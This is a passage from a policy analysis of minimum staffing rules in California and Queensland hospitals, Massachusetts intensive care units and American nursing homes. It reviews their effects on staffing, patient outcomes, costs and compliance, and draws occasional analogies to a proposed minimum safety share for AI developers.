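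Cook and colleagues' result does count against a large effect. In Aiken and colleagues' Californian data, each extra patient per nurse was associated with 15 percent higher odds of failure to rescue. From a starting rate of 17 percent, that would be a rise of about 2 percentage points. Their Pennsylvanian figure, 6 percent, would be a rise of about 0.8 points, which Cook and colleagues could not have detected reliably. The conversion is rough, because the two studies define failure to rescue differently and Aiken and colleagues' average rate was only about 3 percent. A later version, Cook, Gaynor and colleagues' *The Effect of a Hospital Nurse Staffing Mandate on Patient Health Outcomes*, concludes more cautiously that better staffing does not appear to be associated with relative improvements in "measured patient safety".

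Mark and colleagues found that failure to rescue fell more at some Californian hospitals than elsewhere. In Medical Xpress' *More nurses for hospital patients* (2012), Mark says the fall was clearest at hospitals with the largest staffing increases and at hospitals that were already well staffed when the law took effect. The fall at hospitals that added the most staff is consistent with the idea that nurses save lives. But the already well-staffed hospitals had little reason to change because of the law, so their improvement suggests that something else was also improving Californian hospitals.

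The rise in infections is also odd, and may partly reflect better detection. Cook and colleagues found a similar problem with bedsores. Hospitals with fewer patients per nurse reported fewer bedsores before the law but more afterwards. The best-staffed group's rate rose from 2.2 percent in 2000 to 3.2 percent in 2006, although its workloads barely changed. They suspect that nurses there had become better at recording sores that patients already had on arrival, which made up 89 percent of Californian cases in 2003, and they left bedsores out of their main analysis. AI incident counts have the same weakness, because a developer with more safety staff may find and report more failures.

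Spetz, Harless and colleagues (2013), in *Using Minimum Nurse Staffing Regulations to Measure the Relationship*, tested six patient safety outcomes from 2000 to 2006. Raja groups their results with other studies that found mixed effects or none, and argues that all of them stopped too early, because many of the added nurses were new to their wards and needed time to learn. In data through 2008, heart attack patients' stays were 2.6 percent shorter at first, a difference that could have been due to chance, and 6.9 percent shorter after three years. Readmissions within 30 days did not rise, so hospitals were probably not sending people home too soon.

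Raja also argues that deaths are a poor test of this law, because patients in danger of dying are mostly in intensive care, where the ratio did not change. That is a fair reply to studies that found no fall in deaths, but it also makes it less likely that the law saved many lives. The best-supported benefit is faster recovery after a heart attack, which is valuable but less than campaigners for ratios promised. Cook and colleagues suggest the results were modest because extra nurses may help only when combined with good management, equipment or training that the law did not require.

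### Cheaper nurses, fewer aides and fewer beds

The law set a minimum number of licensed nurses, who in California are either registered nurses or licensed vocational nurses. Registered nurses usually train for two to four years, while vocational nurses can qualify in one and work under supervision. In 2000, registered nurses earned 63 percent more per hour than vocational nurses on the same ward. Vocational nurses could fill up to half of the required hours, but this limit had little effect because they made up less than a third of nursing hours at nine in ten hospitals.

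Raja estimates that vocational nurses supplied about a third of the nursing time that the law added. Yet only 15 percent of the Californian nurses whom Aiken and colleagues surveyed reported more use of vocational nurses, while 25 percent reported less. Both findings can be true because the substitution happened mainly at hospitals that had to hire. In Cook and colleagues' data, registered nurses' share of nursing hours stayed at about 86 percent in the hospitals with the heaviest workloads, but rose by almost three percentage points in those that had four to five patients per nurse and so already met the limit.

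Hospitals also seem to have hired younger registered nurses. Their average hourly pay fell by 3.3 percent at the affected hospitals relative to other hospitals. Raja's best explanation is that the affected hospitals shifted towards recent graduates, who count the same under the ratio as nurses with 20 years' experience. A quota for AI safety staff would lack even the guarantee of basic competence that the nurses' licensing exam provides.

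Unions feared that hospitals would dismiss aides and cleaners and give their work to nurses. The state tried to prevent this by excluding care that does not need a licensed nurse from the ratios, so hospitals must staff that work separately, according to its statement of reasons (reproduced in *Nurse-staffing ratios set for January debut*). Even so, 34 percent of nurses told Aiken and colleagues that their hospital had reduced its use of unlicensed care staff, and 27 percent reported less support from services such as housekeeping.

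Raja's data suggest that hospitals cut little other staff time to offset the added nursing. Nursing time rose by 58 minutes per patient per day and total staff time, excluding doctors, by 52, so other staff time fell by about six minutes. Raja attributes the small cut to California's strict rules on which tasks each profession may perform. AI companies have no such rules, so a developer could ask its safety researchers to do other work as well.

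The affected hospitals also cut about 16 beds from an average of 118. On average, 56 percent of beds had been in use, so hospitals could cut many without turning anyone away. Raja could not establish whether they refused patients. The cuts lasted, which suggests that hospitals were reducing the cost of staffing spare beds rather than waiting to fill vacancies. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to do less of the work counted in the ratio, and a regulator might welcome that if the work is risky.

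### Nurses' working lives, costs and closures

In Aiken and colleagues' survey, 29 percent of California nurses had high burnout, against 34 percent in New Jersey and 36 percent in Pennsylvania, and 20 percent were dissatisfied with their jobs, against 26 and 29 percent. California nurses were also less likely to say that their workload made them miss changes in a patient's condition. There are no earlier figures to show how much of the gap existed before the law, and nurses may have been inclined to praise a rule their unions had won. But 62 percent of the more senior nursing managers also agreed that the law had improved care.

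The evidence on pay is inconsistent. In an earlier study, Mark, Harless and Spetz found that nurses' wages grew faster in California than in other states, but they could not rule out the nursing shortage as the cause. Munnich found at most a modest effect, and Raja's results for the state as a whole were inconclusive.

Raja estimates that the wage bill per patient day rose by about 9 percent at the affected hospitals. *Minimum Nurse Staffing Legislation and the Financial Performance of California Hospitals*, by Reiter, Harless and colleagues, compared 203 Californian hospitals with 407 in 12 other states and found that operating margins fell at some of the Californian ones. In a California HealthCare Foundation study quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Mandatory nurse staffing ratios and hospital quality* (2009), hospitals reported trouble finding staff to cover breaks.

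A doctoral dissertation, *California's Minimum Nurse-Staffing Law and its Impact on Hospital Closure, Service Mix*, reports more serious harm. After the law passed, Californian hospitals closed at 2.25 times the rate of matched hospitals, and their emergency departments at 2.84 times the rate. Costly earthquake-safety rules for the state's hospitals in those years could account for some closures. But hospitals with low staffing before the law were the most affected, which suggests the ratios were at least part of the cause.

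Raja's sample of patients includes only hospitals that operated throughout the period, so it cannot show what happened to people whose local hospital shut. If the law caused these closures, an estimate based only on hospitals that stayed open leaves out part of the law's harm.

### Enforcement

The law had no set fines for its first 16 years. When inspectors found a violation, they could require the hospital to write a correction plan, with no fixed deadline, and the state imposed a penalty only if the shortage had put patients in immediate danger. Inspectors relied heavily on complaints, which unions encouraged nurses to make. Enforcement records are poor. Raja cites one count of five staffing violations between 2007 and 2012 and another of 634 between 2008 and 2017.

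Most hospitals complied anyway. In 2006, only seven of the 212 hospitals Raja studied fell short of the required ratio on average over the year. Compliance was less complete on individual shifts. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, 12 percent of medical and surgical nurses had more than the limit of five patients on their last shift, and an annual report would have missed most of these breaches.

Raja suggests that hospitals complied because they feared bad publicity. The rule's simplicity must also have helped. Any nurse can count the patients on a ward and complain to the state, and 44 percent of registered nurses in California hospitals belonged to a union. Few employees of an AI developer could tell whether the company was giving 20 percent of its compute to safety.

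A 2019 law added fines, starting in January 2020, of $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one. Hospitals still have no general duty to report nurse shortages, according to the California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022). Within months of the fines taking effect, the state relaxed the ratios to help hospitals cope with the pandemic. It had already granted waivers to at least 38 rural hospitals and given county hospitals an extra year to comply.

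The 1999 law also covered separate psychiatric hospitals, but they went much longer without ratios. In April 2025, the California Nurses Association (2025) complained that the state had never set any for them. A December 2025 draft would require one licensed nurse for every six adult patients, according to the California Hospital Association (2025). The California Health and Safety Code now requires the state to adopt permanent ratios no later than July 2027, almost 28 years after the law passed.

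## Nurse ratios in Queensland and in Massachusetts intensive care

Nurse ratios took effect in both Queensland and Massachusetts in 2016. In Queensland, nurses' workloads fell and so did patient deaths. In Massachusetts, staffing rose about as much as in states without such a law, and death rates did not measurably change. One explanation is that Queensland required more nurses than its hospitals had been providing, while Massachusetts required fewer. But the two laws also applied to different kinds of ward and counted nurses differently.

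### Queensland's rule

From July 2016, 27 public hospitals in Queensland had to provide at least one nurse for every four patients on morning and afternoon shifts, and one for every seven at night. The Queensland Government's *Hospital and Health Boards Amendment Regulation (No. 2) 2016* (2016) applied these ratios to adult medical and surgical wards, and to mental health wards at two of the hospitals. Hospitals round the number of nurses to the nearest whole number, with exact halves rounded down. A ward of 28 patients needs seven nurses by day and four at night. Because of the rounding, a small ward needs only one nurse for six patients by day or ten at night.

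The limit is an average over the ward, so nurses can share out patients by need. With 12 patients and three nurses, one nurse might take the two sickest while the others take five each. *About ratios*, Queensland Health's guide for staff, says hospitals face no direct penalties for falling short. Hospitals report their breaches, repeated breaches lead to a local review, and the minister can grant temporary exemptions. The government expected hospitals to pay for the ratios out of existing budgets, according to its *Explanatory notes for SL 2016 No. 106* (2016).

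### Fewer deaths in Queensland

Before the ratios began, medical and surgical nurses in 68 of Queensland's public hospitals had an average of 5.5 patients each. *Case for hospital nurse-to-patient ratio legislation in Queensland, Australia, hospitals* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2020) found that each extra patient per nurse was associated with 12 percent higher odds of death within 30 days. This correlation, like similar ones in California, could reflect better management at well-staffed hospitals.

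The same researchers then studied the effects of the change and published the results in The Lancet. *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021), a presentation of that study, describes how they compared the 27 covered hospitals with 28 others in the state, before the ratios and two years after. They took staffing levels from surveys of nurses, and outcomes from the records of about 232,000 patients before and 257,000 after. Workloads fell by nearly one patient per nurse at the covered hospitals and stayed the same at the others, according to QUT (2021), a Queensland university that took part.

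| Change after the ratios began | Covered hospitals | Comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of death within 30 days | 11% lower (95% range: 5% to 16% lower) | 7% higher (3% lower to 17% higher) |
| Odds of readmission | No change (5% lower to 4% higher) | 6% higher (1% to 12% higher) |
| Length of stay | Fell, by 5% more than at comparison hospitals | Fell |

Aiken and colleagues estimate that the covered hospitals avoided 145 deaths, 255 readmissions and 29,222 days of hospital care. They put the savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions at more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. Some of those savings may never have appeared in a budget, because a hospital that gives a freed bed to another patient treats more people but spends no less.

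Queensland Health says it started with wards where it thought the evidence was clear and the ratios were easier to introduce, and left out others partly because their patients were at lower risk. The 27 hospitals were therefore not chosen at random. A difference-in-differences comparison can still be valid when hospitals differ, provided they would have changed in the same way without the law. The researchers had only one period before the ratios and one after, so they could not check whether the two groups had been following the same trend. If deaths were already falling faster at the covered hospitals, the researchers would have wrongly attributed that difference to the ratios.

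The size of the result is another reason for caution. Dividing the covered hospitals' odds ratio for death (0.89) by the comparison hospitals' (1.07) gives 0.83, a relative fall of 17 percent in the odds of death. But when the researchers compared changes in staffing with changes in deaths, they found that each one-patient reduction in a nurse's workload was associated with only 7 percent lower odds of death, with a plausible range of 1 to 14 percent. Since workloads fell by slightly less than one patient per nurse, the extra nurses account for less than half of the 17 percent. Chance or unrelated improvements could explain the rest. Errors in the staffing figures could too, because they would make the estimated effect of nurses too small. Those figures came from surveys that only about three in ten nurses answered, and the first survey ran in May 2016, the month the law passed, when nurses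 had a reason to stress how busy they were. The 7 percent is the safer estimate of the extra nurses' effect.

The study also does not show where the nurses came from. Hospitals with no extra money could have moved them from wards the law did not cover. The researchers looked only at medical and surgical wards, so they would have missed any harm this caused elsewhere.

### Massachusetts intensive care units

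Massachusetts General Court's *Section 231*, a law from June 2014, requires that each intensive care nurse be assigned one or two patients, depending on how stable the patients are. Nurses judge stability partly with an acuity tool, a scoring system for how much care a patient needs, which each hospital develops or chooses. Massachusetts Health Policy Commission's *958 CMR 8.00*, the regulation implementing the law, forbids hospitals to assign any intensive care nurse more than two patients. Teaching hospitals had to comply by March 2016 for most units, and other hospitals by January 2017.

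*Patient Outcomes After the Introduction of Statewide ICU Nurse Staffing Regulations* (Law, Stevens and colleagues, 2018) compared six teaching hospitals in Massachusetts with 114 in other states. Only three of the six supplied staffing figures, covering 11 intensive care units. In those units, the average fell from 1.38 patients per nurse to 1.28, equivalent to about one more nurse per shift in a 20-bed unit. In other states it fell from 1.35 to 1.31 over the same period, and the difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance.

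The researchers divided the number of deaths by the number expected from how ill the patients were. This ratio fell from 1.20 to 1.15 in Massachusetts and from 1.15 to 1.09 in other states. Relative to other states, the odds of death in Massachusetts rose by 1 percent, with a plausible range from a 4 percent fall to a 6 percent rise. The complication rate, which combined two kinds of infection with pressure ulcers and injuries from falls, went from 0.68 to 0.67 percent in Massachusetts and did not change elsewhere. Results were similar for patients on ventilators and for community hospitals. Unlike the Queensland team, Law and colleagues could check the two years before the deadline, and they found that deaths had followed parallel trends in Massachusetts and other states.

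Opponents of ratios cited this study against a 2018 ballot measure on nurse staffing, according to RAND's *On Nurse Staffing Ballot Measure, Massachusetts Voters Should Look to Evidence* (2018). In 2023 a nursing director at Park Nicollet Methodist Hospital enclosed the study with a letter urging Minnesota's legislators to reject a ratio bill. But the law barely changed staffing, so the study provides little evidence on whether more nurses save lives. Anica Law, the lead researcher, made this point in WBUR's *Mass. Law On ICU Nurse Staffing Ratios Has Had Little Effect* (2018), saying the study was about "the effect of the law and not the effect of nurse staffing".

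### Whether a floor has to bind

At 1.38 patients per nurse, a Massachusetts unit with 20 patients already had 14 or 15 nurses, more than the ten required by a limit of two patients per nurse. The requirement to give each of the sickest patients their own nurse could still have forced hospitals to hire, but hospitals chose the scoring system that helped decide which patients qualified. Allan Walkey, the study's senior author, thinks the small change in staffing probably explains why patients did no better, according to Boston University's *Massachusetts ICU Nurse Staffing Regulations Had Little Impact* (2018).

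Queensland's limits were much further from existing practice than Massachusetts's. A ward that only just met them on all three shifts would average 4.7 patients per nurse, while the state's hospitals had been averaging 5.5. Before the law, 83 percent of the hospitals in the study had more than 4.5 patients per nurse (Physician's Weekly, 2021). Afterwards, 58 percent did. That figure includes hospitals the law did not cover, but most of the improvement was at the covered ones.

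Massachusetts set its ratio only for intensive care, while Queensland left intensive care out, so these two cases can't rule out that the type of ward explains their different results. Law told WBUR that staffing may vary much more on ordinary wards, so a ratio there could have a larger effect. But in California, where ratios applied to ordinary wards throughout the state, staffing rose mainly at hospitals that began below the minimum. Even among similar wards, the effect on staffing depended on whether a hospital already met the minimum.

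Each added nurse could also help less where staffing is already high. A nurse who looks after only one or two patients may not give much better care when her workload falls. If so, even a strict limit that forced intensive care units to hire might save few lives. Massachusetts provides no test of this, because its staffing hardly changed relative to other states.

The Massachusetts study had enough patients to detect a large fall in deaths. Law and colleagues calculated that they needed 7,000 patients to detect a 10 percent change, and they had about 30,000 in each period. They would probably have detected a fall like the 11 percent at Queensland's covered hospitals. But relative to other states, nursing time per patient rose by only about 5 percent in Massachusetts, against roughly 20 percent in Queensland if workloads there fell from 5.5 to 4.6 patients per nurse. If extra nursing time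 had the same effect in both places, deaths in Massachusetts would have fallen by about 2 percent, too little for the study to detect. The staffing figures are weaker evidence still, and they would miss larger staffing changes at the three hospitals that supplied no figures.

Massachusetts had the stricter rule. It set a limit for every individual nurse, while Queensland allowed averaging and imposed no fines. Yet only Queensland's hospitals changed. They may not have needed fines, because the state that made the rule also runs the hospitals. A government regulating private AI developers would not have that advantage.

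There is therefore good evidence that a minimum raises staffing only if it exceeds what hospitals already provide. The evidence that patients then benefit is mixed, since California's ratios forced many hospitals to hire nurses without a detectable fall in deaths. A minimum that has no effect at first may still matter later. Law and colleagues suggest that the Massachusetts law could stop hospitals from cutting nurses in future, but they had only one year of follow-up and could not test this. A minimum safety share set at what AI developers already spend might similarly help if competition would otherwise push spending down.

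### When hospitals miss the minimum

A minimum set above existing staffing levels can also fail to raise them. South Korea requires two nurses for every five patients, but the rule counts all the nurses a hospital employs across every shift, so fewer are on duty at any one time than the ratio suggests. In 2013, only 63 percent of the country's larger hospitals complied, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*, a study of Korean surgical patients.

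Shortages of nurses have the same effect. *Using Behaviour Diagnostics to Identify Enablers and Barriers* reports that Eastern Health, a large health service in the Australian state of Victoria, was breaching the legal ratios daily because it did not have enough staff. In Canberra, an opposition politician said that 27 percent of shifts fell short of ratios agreed between the government and the nurses' union. Canberra Daily adds that the government had already recruited the 90 nurses planned for the first stage. Her figure comes from a political dispute, but the health minister would not give a date for full compliance.

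Governments may also suspend a minimum requirement just when it would be most restrictive. In 2019 Germany began to limit intensive care nurses' workloads, at first to an average of 2.5 patients per nurse by day and 3.5 by night, which was looser than the Massachusetts rule. *Between care for others and self-care*, a German article on nursing in the pandemic, reports that the government suspended the limits in March 2020 and restored them for intensive care in August. By October it was considering another suspension.

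### Averages and limits at all times

| What the rule limits | Where | What a hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Each nurse's patients | Massachusetts intensive care | Give a nurse fewer patients than the limit, but never more |
| The ward's patients at all times, including breaks | California | Bring in extra nurses to cover breaks |
| The ward's average on each shift | Queensland | Give one nurse more patients if another has fewer |
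| An average over a month or longer | Hypothetical | Make up for short-staffed days with well-staffed ones |

Averaging over a ward suits patients whose needs differ, but it creates a loophole. Under Queensland's rule, a nurse who looks after a single patient counts as much as any other, according to Queensland Health's compliance page *Cairns and Hinterland Hospital and Health Service*. Suppose a ward has 28 patients and seven nurses, one of whom is a team leader who takes one patient and spends the rest of the shift on administration. The other six nurses average 4.5 patients each, and the ward still complies. Unless a staffing rule for AI developers counted hours, a developer could similarly count an engineer who spends an hour a week on safety as a safety employee.

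The loophole makes Queensland's compliance figures harder to interpret. Hospitals reported meeting the ratio on 98 percent of shifts in the first three months and on 99 or 100 percent since then. Either they had hired in advance, or many wards needed few changes to formally comply. The nurses' reports of lighter workloads are better evidence that staffing improved.

Queensland Health's *Gold Coast Hospital and Health Service* shows that the state checks every morning, afternoon and night shift separately, so extra nurses on Monday cannot make up for too few on Sunday. In England, *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* covered 626,313 admissions to 185 hospital units. The risk of death rose by about 8 percent for each day, among a patient's first five, on which registered nurses provided less care than the ward's average. Emergencies could have made some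 of those days more dangerous for other reasons. Even so, a ward can meet a monthly average while leaving some patients short of care on the days they need it most, and better staffing later cannot help patients who have already died or gone home.

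## Minimum staffing rules in American nursing homes

Most American states require nursing homes to provide a minimum amount of nursing time for each resident. In 2024 the federal government adopted a national minimum that most homes did not meet, but it repealed the rule before homes had to comply. Researchers studying the state rules have found good evidence of how homes meet a minimum with cheaper staff. The federal rule set a demanding minimum for an industry that was short of workers and received no extra payments to cover their wages.

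### Hours per resident day

American nursing homes employ registered nurses, licensed practical nurses (called vocational nurses in California) and nurse aides. The aides help residents wash, dress, eat and use the toilet. They work about 60 percent of all nursing hours, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

Regulators usually measure staffing in hours per resident day, which is the hours nursing staff work in a day divided by the number of residents. If the nurses and aides in a home with 100 residents work a total of 300 hours in a day, the home provides 3.0 hours per resident day. That is an average of 12.5 people on duty at any time, or one for every eight residents.

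Better Care Playbook's *What to Know About Nursing Home Staffing Minimums* counts 36 states with minimums in 2021. They ranged from less than one hour of care per resident per day in Arizona to 4.1 hours in Washington, DC. A home can meet a daily total with few staff at night if it has enough in the morning. Operators like that flexibility, while residents' advocates prefer a ratio of staff to residents, which is easier to understand and monitor. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, a legal organisation that represents patients, describes a 2003 study of eight states, two of which had set different requirements for different times of day. Homes under such rules moved some staff from days to nights and weekends.

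### What the state minimums changed

Several researchers have compared homes before and after a state raised its minimum. Park's 2007 dissertation, *The Effects of State Minimum Staffing Standards on Staffing, Quality of Care*, followed 15,217 homes from 1998 to 2001, while some states raised their minimums and others did not. It led to a 2009 article by Park and Sally Stearns. The economist John Bowblis studied homes nationwide from 1999 to 2004.

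Other studies looked at individual states. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2014) measured what happened after California raised its minimum in 2000 and Ohio did so in 2002. *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare* (Matsudaira, 2014) also studied a California rule. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) compared California with neighbouring states after California raised its minimum again in 2018.

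| Study | Effect on staffing | Effect on residents and inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Park | Up 12 minutes per resident per day at nonprofit homes that began low, up 2 minutes at for-profit homes that began low | Less use of physical restraints and fewer citations for breaking federal rules; no change in the share of residents with pressure ulcers, stiffened joints, incontinence or catheters |
| Bowblis | Total hours rose | Fewer new pressure ulcers and fewer citations, but more use of catheters and antipsychotic drugs |
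| Chen and Grabowski | Total hours up 5% | Share of homes with a severe citation down 60%, fewer stiffened joints, four other measures unchanged |
| Matsudaira | Aide hours up 10% on average and up to 30% at some homes | No effect on residents' outcomes or overall quality |
| Bowblis and Brunt | Total hours up 4.8%, aide hours up 6.5% | Improvement on 3 of 13 measures |

All five studies found that staffing rose, and where they separated homes by starting level, staffing usually rose most in those that began below the new minimum. But some homes already above it reduced their staffing. Park estimated a fall of about three minutes per resident per day at well-staffed for-profit homes, although this could be due to chance. Chen and Grabowski found that the best-staffed quarter of homes cut aide hours. Managers may have treated the legal minimum as the normal level. A 1998 change in how Medicare,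 the public insurance programme for older people, paid nursing homes may also have pushed some to cut costs. If AI developers behaved the same way, requiring them to devote at least 10 percent of staff or computing power to safety could lead a developer that had been devoting 15 percent to devote less.

The evidence that residents benefited is weaker. Matsudaira found that the homes that had to add the most staff improved no more than the others, which matches what Cook and colleagues had found in Californian hospitals. Park found a similar pattern. Citations fell by 15 to 17 percent at homes that were already well staffed. Among homes that began with low staffing, they fell by only 6 percent at for-profit homes and 14 percent at nonprofit ones. Park suggests that other quality programmes, which many states introduced at the same time, may have caused some of the improvement.

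Another, more favourable part of Park's dissertation used the changes in state minimums to isolate the effect of staffing, and found that extra staff hours reduced new cases of pressure ulcers, stiffened joints and catheter use. Counting new cases is the better test because some residents arrive with these problems. So the state rules may have helped residents in ways that cruder measures missed.

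Most of the staffing increases were also small. Bowblis and Brunt's 4.8 percent increase amounts to 11 minutes per resident per day, and a benefit from so little extra time would be hard to detect. But the three improvements they found are not strong evidence of a benefit. Only the improvement in incontinence met the usual threshold for statistical significance. The other two met a looser threshold that about one in ten measures would meet by chance.

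### Cheaper hours and uncounted staff

The laws that Chen and Grabowski studied counted an hour of a registered nurse's work the same as an hour of an aide's, which gave homes a reason to meet the minimum with the cheapest staff. After the minimums rose, aides and practical nurses worked more hours per resident and registered nurses worked fewer.

California had made this substitution more attractive in 2000, when it stopped counting each hour from a registered or practical nurse as two. Suppose an aide costs $15 an hour and a registered nurse costs $28. Under double counting, a home paid $14 for each counted hour from the nurse, less than it paid for an aide. After the change, a counted hour from the nurse cost $28, almost twice as much as one from the aide. However, double counting had also allowed a home to halve its actual staffing hours by using only nurses and still report the same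 total.

Bowblis found that nursing homes' response to minimum staffing rules depended on how much of their income came from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Homes that relied heavily on Medicaid added registered nurses, while those that relied on it less cut licensed staff. He argues that the latter could not raise their other income to pay for the required staff, so they may have met the required total with aides.

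Chen and Grabowski found that homes also cut the hours of housekeeping, kitchen and activities staff, whom the law did not count. The cuts were largest at homes that had started with the most staff overall. If aides then do some of the cleaning and serve meals, recorded nursing hours rise by more than the nursing care residents receive. Residents may also lose activities they enjoyed, a loss that few quality measures record.

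A separate minimum for each grade of staff limits this substitution but is harder for homes to meet. In 2018 California began requiring a total of 3.5 hours, including at least 2.4 from aides. By 2019 about 90 percent of homes met the total, but only about 70 percent met the aide requirement, according to Bowblis and Brunt.

Florida later loosened its rules. *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes* (Peterson and Jester, 2025) describes a 2022 law that reduced the required aide time from 2.5 hours to 2. The required total stayed at 3.6 hours, and licensed nurses still had to provide one of them, but homes could fill the remaining 0.6 hours with other staff, such as feeding assistants. A home that already employed feeding assistants could therefore count their hours toward the total, cut aide time and still comply.

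### Checking the hours

For years, most data on nursing home staffing came from annual state inspections, and the homes supplied most of the figures. In the eight states of the 2003 study, most inspectors checked a sample of schedules, time sheets or payroll records. Some chose a random period, and others looked at the time just before the visit. A manager who expected an inspection could schedule extra staff beforehand, and the count would then overstate staffing for the rest of the year.

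Compliance figures from this period conflict. In Park's inspection data for 2001, 24 percent of medium-sized Californian homes met the state minimum, which Park calculated as 3.26 hours. California's health department reviewed 111 homes that year and estimated that 67 percent provided at least 3.2 hours. The samples and thresholds differed slightly, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

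The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began collecting payroll-based records from nursing homes in 2016. Medical Xpress' *New data resource reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) explains that the 2010 Affordable Care Act required this. The records gave researchers staffing figures for every day of the year.

Geng and Stevenson (2019) used the new data in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* and found large daily swings in staffing and low levels at weekends. CMS bases the level it expects of a home on how much care its residents need. Claims Journal (2019) reported that 91 percent of homes met the expected level for registered nurses less than 60 percent of the time. The expected level was a benchmark for public ratings, so these homes were not necessarily breaking the law. David Grabowski, who also worked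 on the study, told McKnight's in *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* that the older staffing data had suffered from reporting bias.

Federal law requires nursing homes to have a registered nurse for at least eight hours every day and a licensed nurse at all hours. The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found that weekends accounted for 65 percent of the days in 2018 when homes reported staffing below these minimums, though weekends make up only 29 percent of the week.

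CMS used the daily records for its public star ratings but not to enforce the daily requirements. In 2018 it announced that a home with seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse would get the lowest staffing rating. Homes with fewer such days did not face this penalty. The number of homes reporting seven or more then fell by 27 percent. Some homes probably changed their schedules, and others may have kept better records.

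Payroll records are harder to fake than a figure on an inspection form, but HHS OIG notes that homes still submit the records themselves. In the years the eight-state study covered, Vermont went further by requiring monthly staffing reports and comparing them with payroll. Payroll records also show only who was paid to work, so an auditor can confirm that an aide was present for eight hours without knowing how much of that time she spent with residents.

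### The federal standard of 2024

President Biden announced in 2022 that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) would set a national minimum for nursing home staffing. The agency received more than 46,000 public comments on its proposal and published the final rule in May 2024. CMS's *Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2024) set a minimum for total nursing staff and separate minimums for registered nurses and aides, which made it harder to replace nurses with cheaper staff. It also required a registered nurse on site day and night.

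| Requirement | Daily hours in a home with 100 residents | Daily hours in a home with 30 residents | Deadline for most homes | Deadline for rural homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.48 total nursing hours per resident | 348 | 104.4 | May 2026 | May 2027 |
| A registered nurse on site at all times | 24 | 24 | May 2026 | May 2027 |
| 0.55 registered nurse hours per resident | 55 | 16.5 | May 2027 | May 2029 |
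| 2.45 aide hours per resident | 245 | 73.5 | May 2027 | May 2029 |

The minimums for registered nurses and aides added up to 3.00 hours, so a home could choose which staff provided the remaining 0.48. For a home with fewer than 44 residents, the requirement to have a registered nurse around the clock was stricter than the minimum of 0.55 hours per resident. This fixed cost helps to explain why small rural homes objected so strongly.

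CMS calculated that more than 79 percent of homes would have to add staff to meet the minimum. Werner (2026), a health economist, wrote in a comment to the agency, *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*, that two-thirds of homes were below the minimum in every month of 2023. The minimum would therefore have been binding for most homes, unlike the nurse limit in Massachusetts intensive care.

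Homes in areas with too few workers could apply for an exemption. The local nursing workforce had to be at least 20 percent below the national average, and the home had to show that it was trying to hire and spending money on staff. It also had to tell residents how far it fell short of the requirements. Even with an exemption, a home needed a registered nurse on site for at least 16 hours a day instead of 24. Homes were ineligible if they had failed to submit payroll data to CMS or if inspectors had recently cited them for the most dangerous staff shortages. Homes that broke the rule without an exemption risked fines, a ban on payment for new residents or the loss of their Medicare and Medicaid contracts.

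The best available cost figures come from CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), which reused the method behind the agency's original estimates. It puts the savings from repealing the rule at $55.1 billion over ten years. About $33 billion of that comes from the separate minimums for registered nurses and aides, which were meant to keep homes from substituting cheaper staff and were the most expensive part of the rule. By 2034, with every requirement in force, the rule would have cost about $6.6 billion a year, or $15 per resident per day if the number of residents stayed at 1.2 million. These estimates generally leave out the exemptions, which would have lowered the cost.

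Werner's team projected that the rule would save about 13,000 lives a year. At the 2034 cost, that is roughly $510,000 per life, which would be cheap for a safety regulation. But the projection assumes that homes would reach the required levels, which many had failed to do under state rules. It also assumes that extra staff would prevent deaths, for which Werner cites Patricia Tong's 2011 study of deaths under California's nursing home staffing laws. Matsudaira's null result for California and the mixed findings elsewhere give reason to doubt so large a benefit. If the rule saved a tenth as many people, each life saved would cost about $5 million.

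### Lawsuits, a moratorium and repeal

Republican-led states and industry groups sued to block the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025). Federal district courts in Texas and Iowa struck down its main requirements in 2025. The Texas court relied on the major questions doctrine, which says that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance. Congress had required a registered nurse for eight hours a day and otherwise enough nursing to meet residents' needs. The court concluded that these requirements did not give the health department authority to set the new minimums.

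In a budget law of 4 July 2025, Congress prohibited CMS from enforcing the staffing standards until 30 September 2034. CMS then repealed the standards in December 2025, effective 2 February 2026, and restored the older requirement that a registered nurse be on duty eight hours a day.

CMS had changed its mind about the policy as well as the law. It now objected that the rule set the same staffing minimums for every home, regardless of local labour supply or how ill the residents were. HHS (2025), the health department's announcement, presented the repeal as a way to expand access to care in rural and tribal areas. Yet CMS estimated that the repeal would cost Medicare $3.26 billion over ten years, presumably because residents of poorly staffed homes need more hospital treatment.

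A federal agency that used a general power to protect the public to set a minimum safety share for AI developers could face the same legal objection. Congress could avoid it by writing the percentage into law or by explicitly authorising an agency to choose one, though a later Congress could still change or repeal the rule.

Penn LDI reports that Senator Ron Wyden has since introduced a bill that would restore the minimum staffing and round-the-clock nurse requirements and permanently fund inspections, but the industry and Republicans strongly oppose it. For now, homes in states without their own minimums must meet only the older federal requirements.

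### Too few workers and no extra money

Operators argued that there were too few workers to hire and that they lacked the money to pay them. Medicaid supplies about two-thirds of nursing home revenue, and operators blame its low payments for their staffing problems. Rural homes added that they were too remote to attract nurses. The National Indian Health Board, which speaks for tribal governments on health, told CMS that the rule would be catastrophic for efforts to keep tribal homes open. If a local home closed, elders might have to leave their communities.

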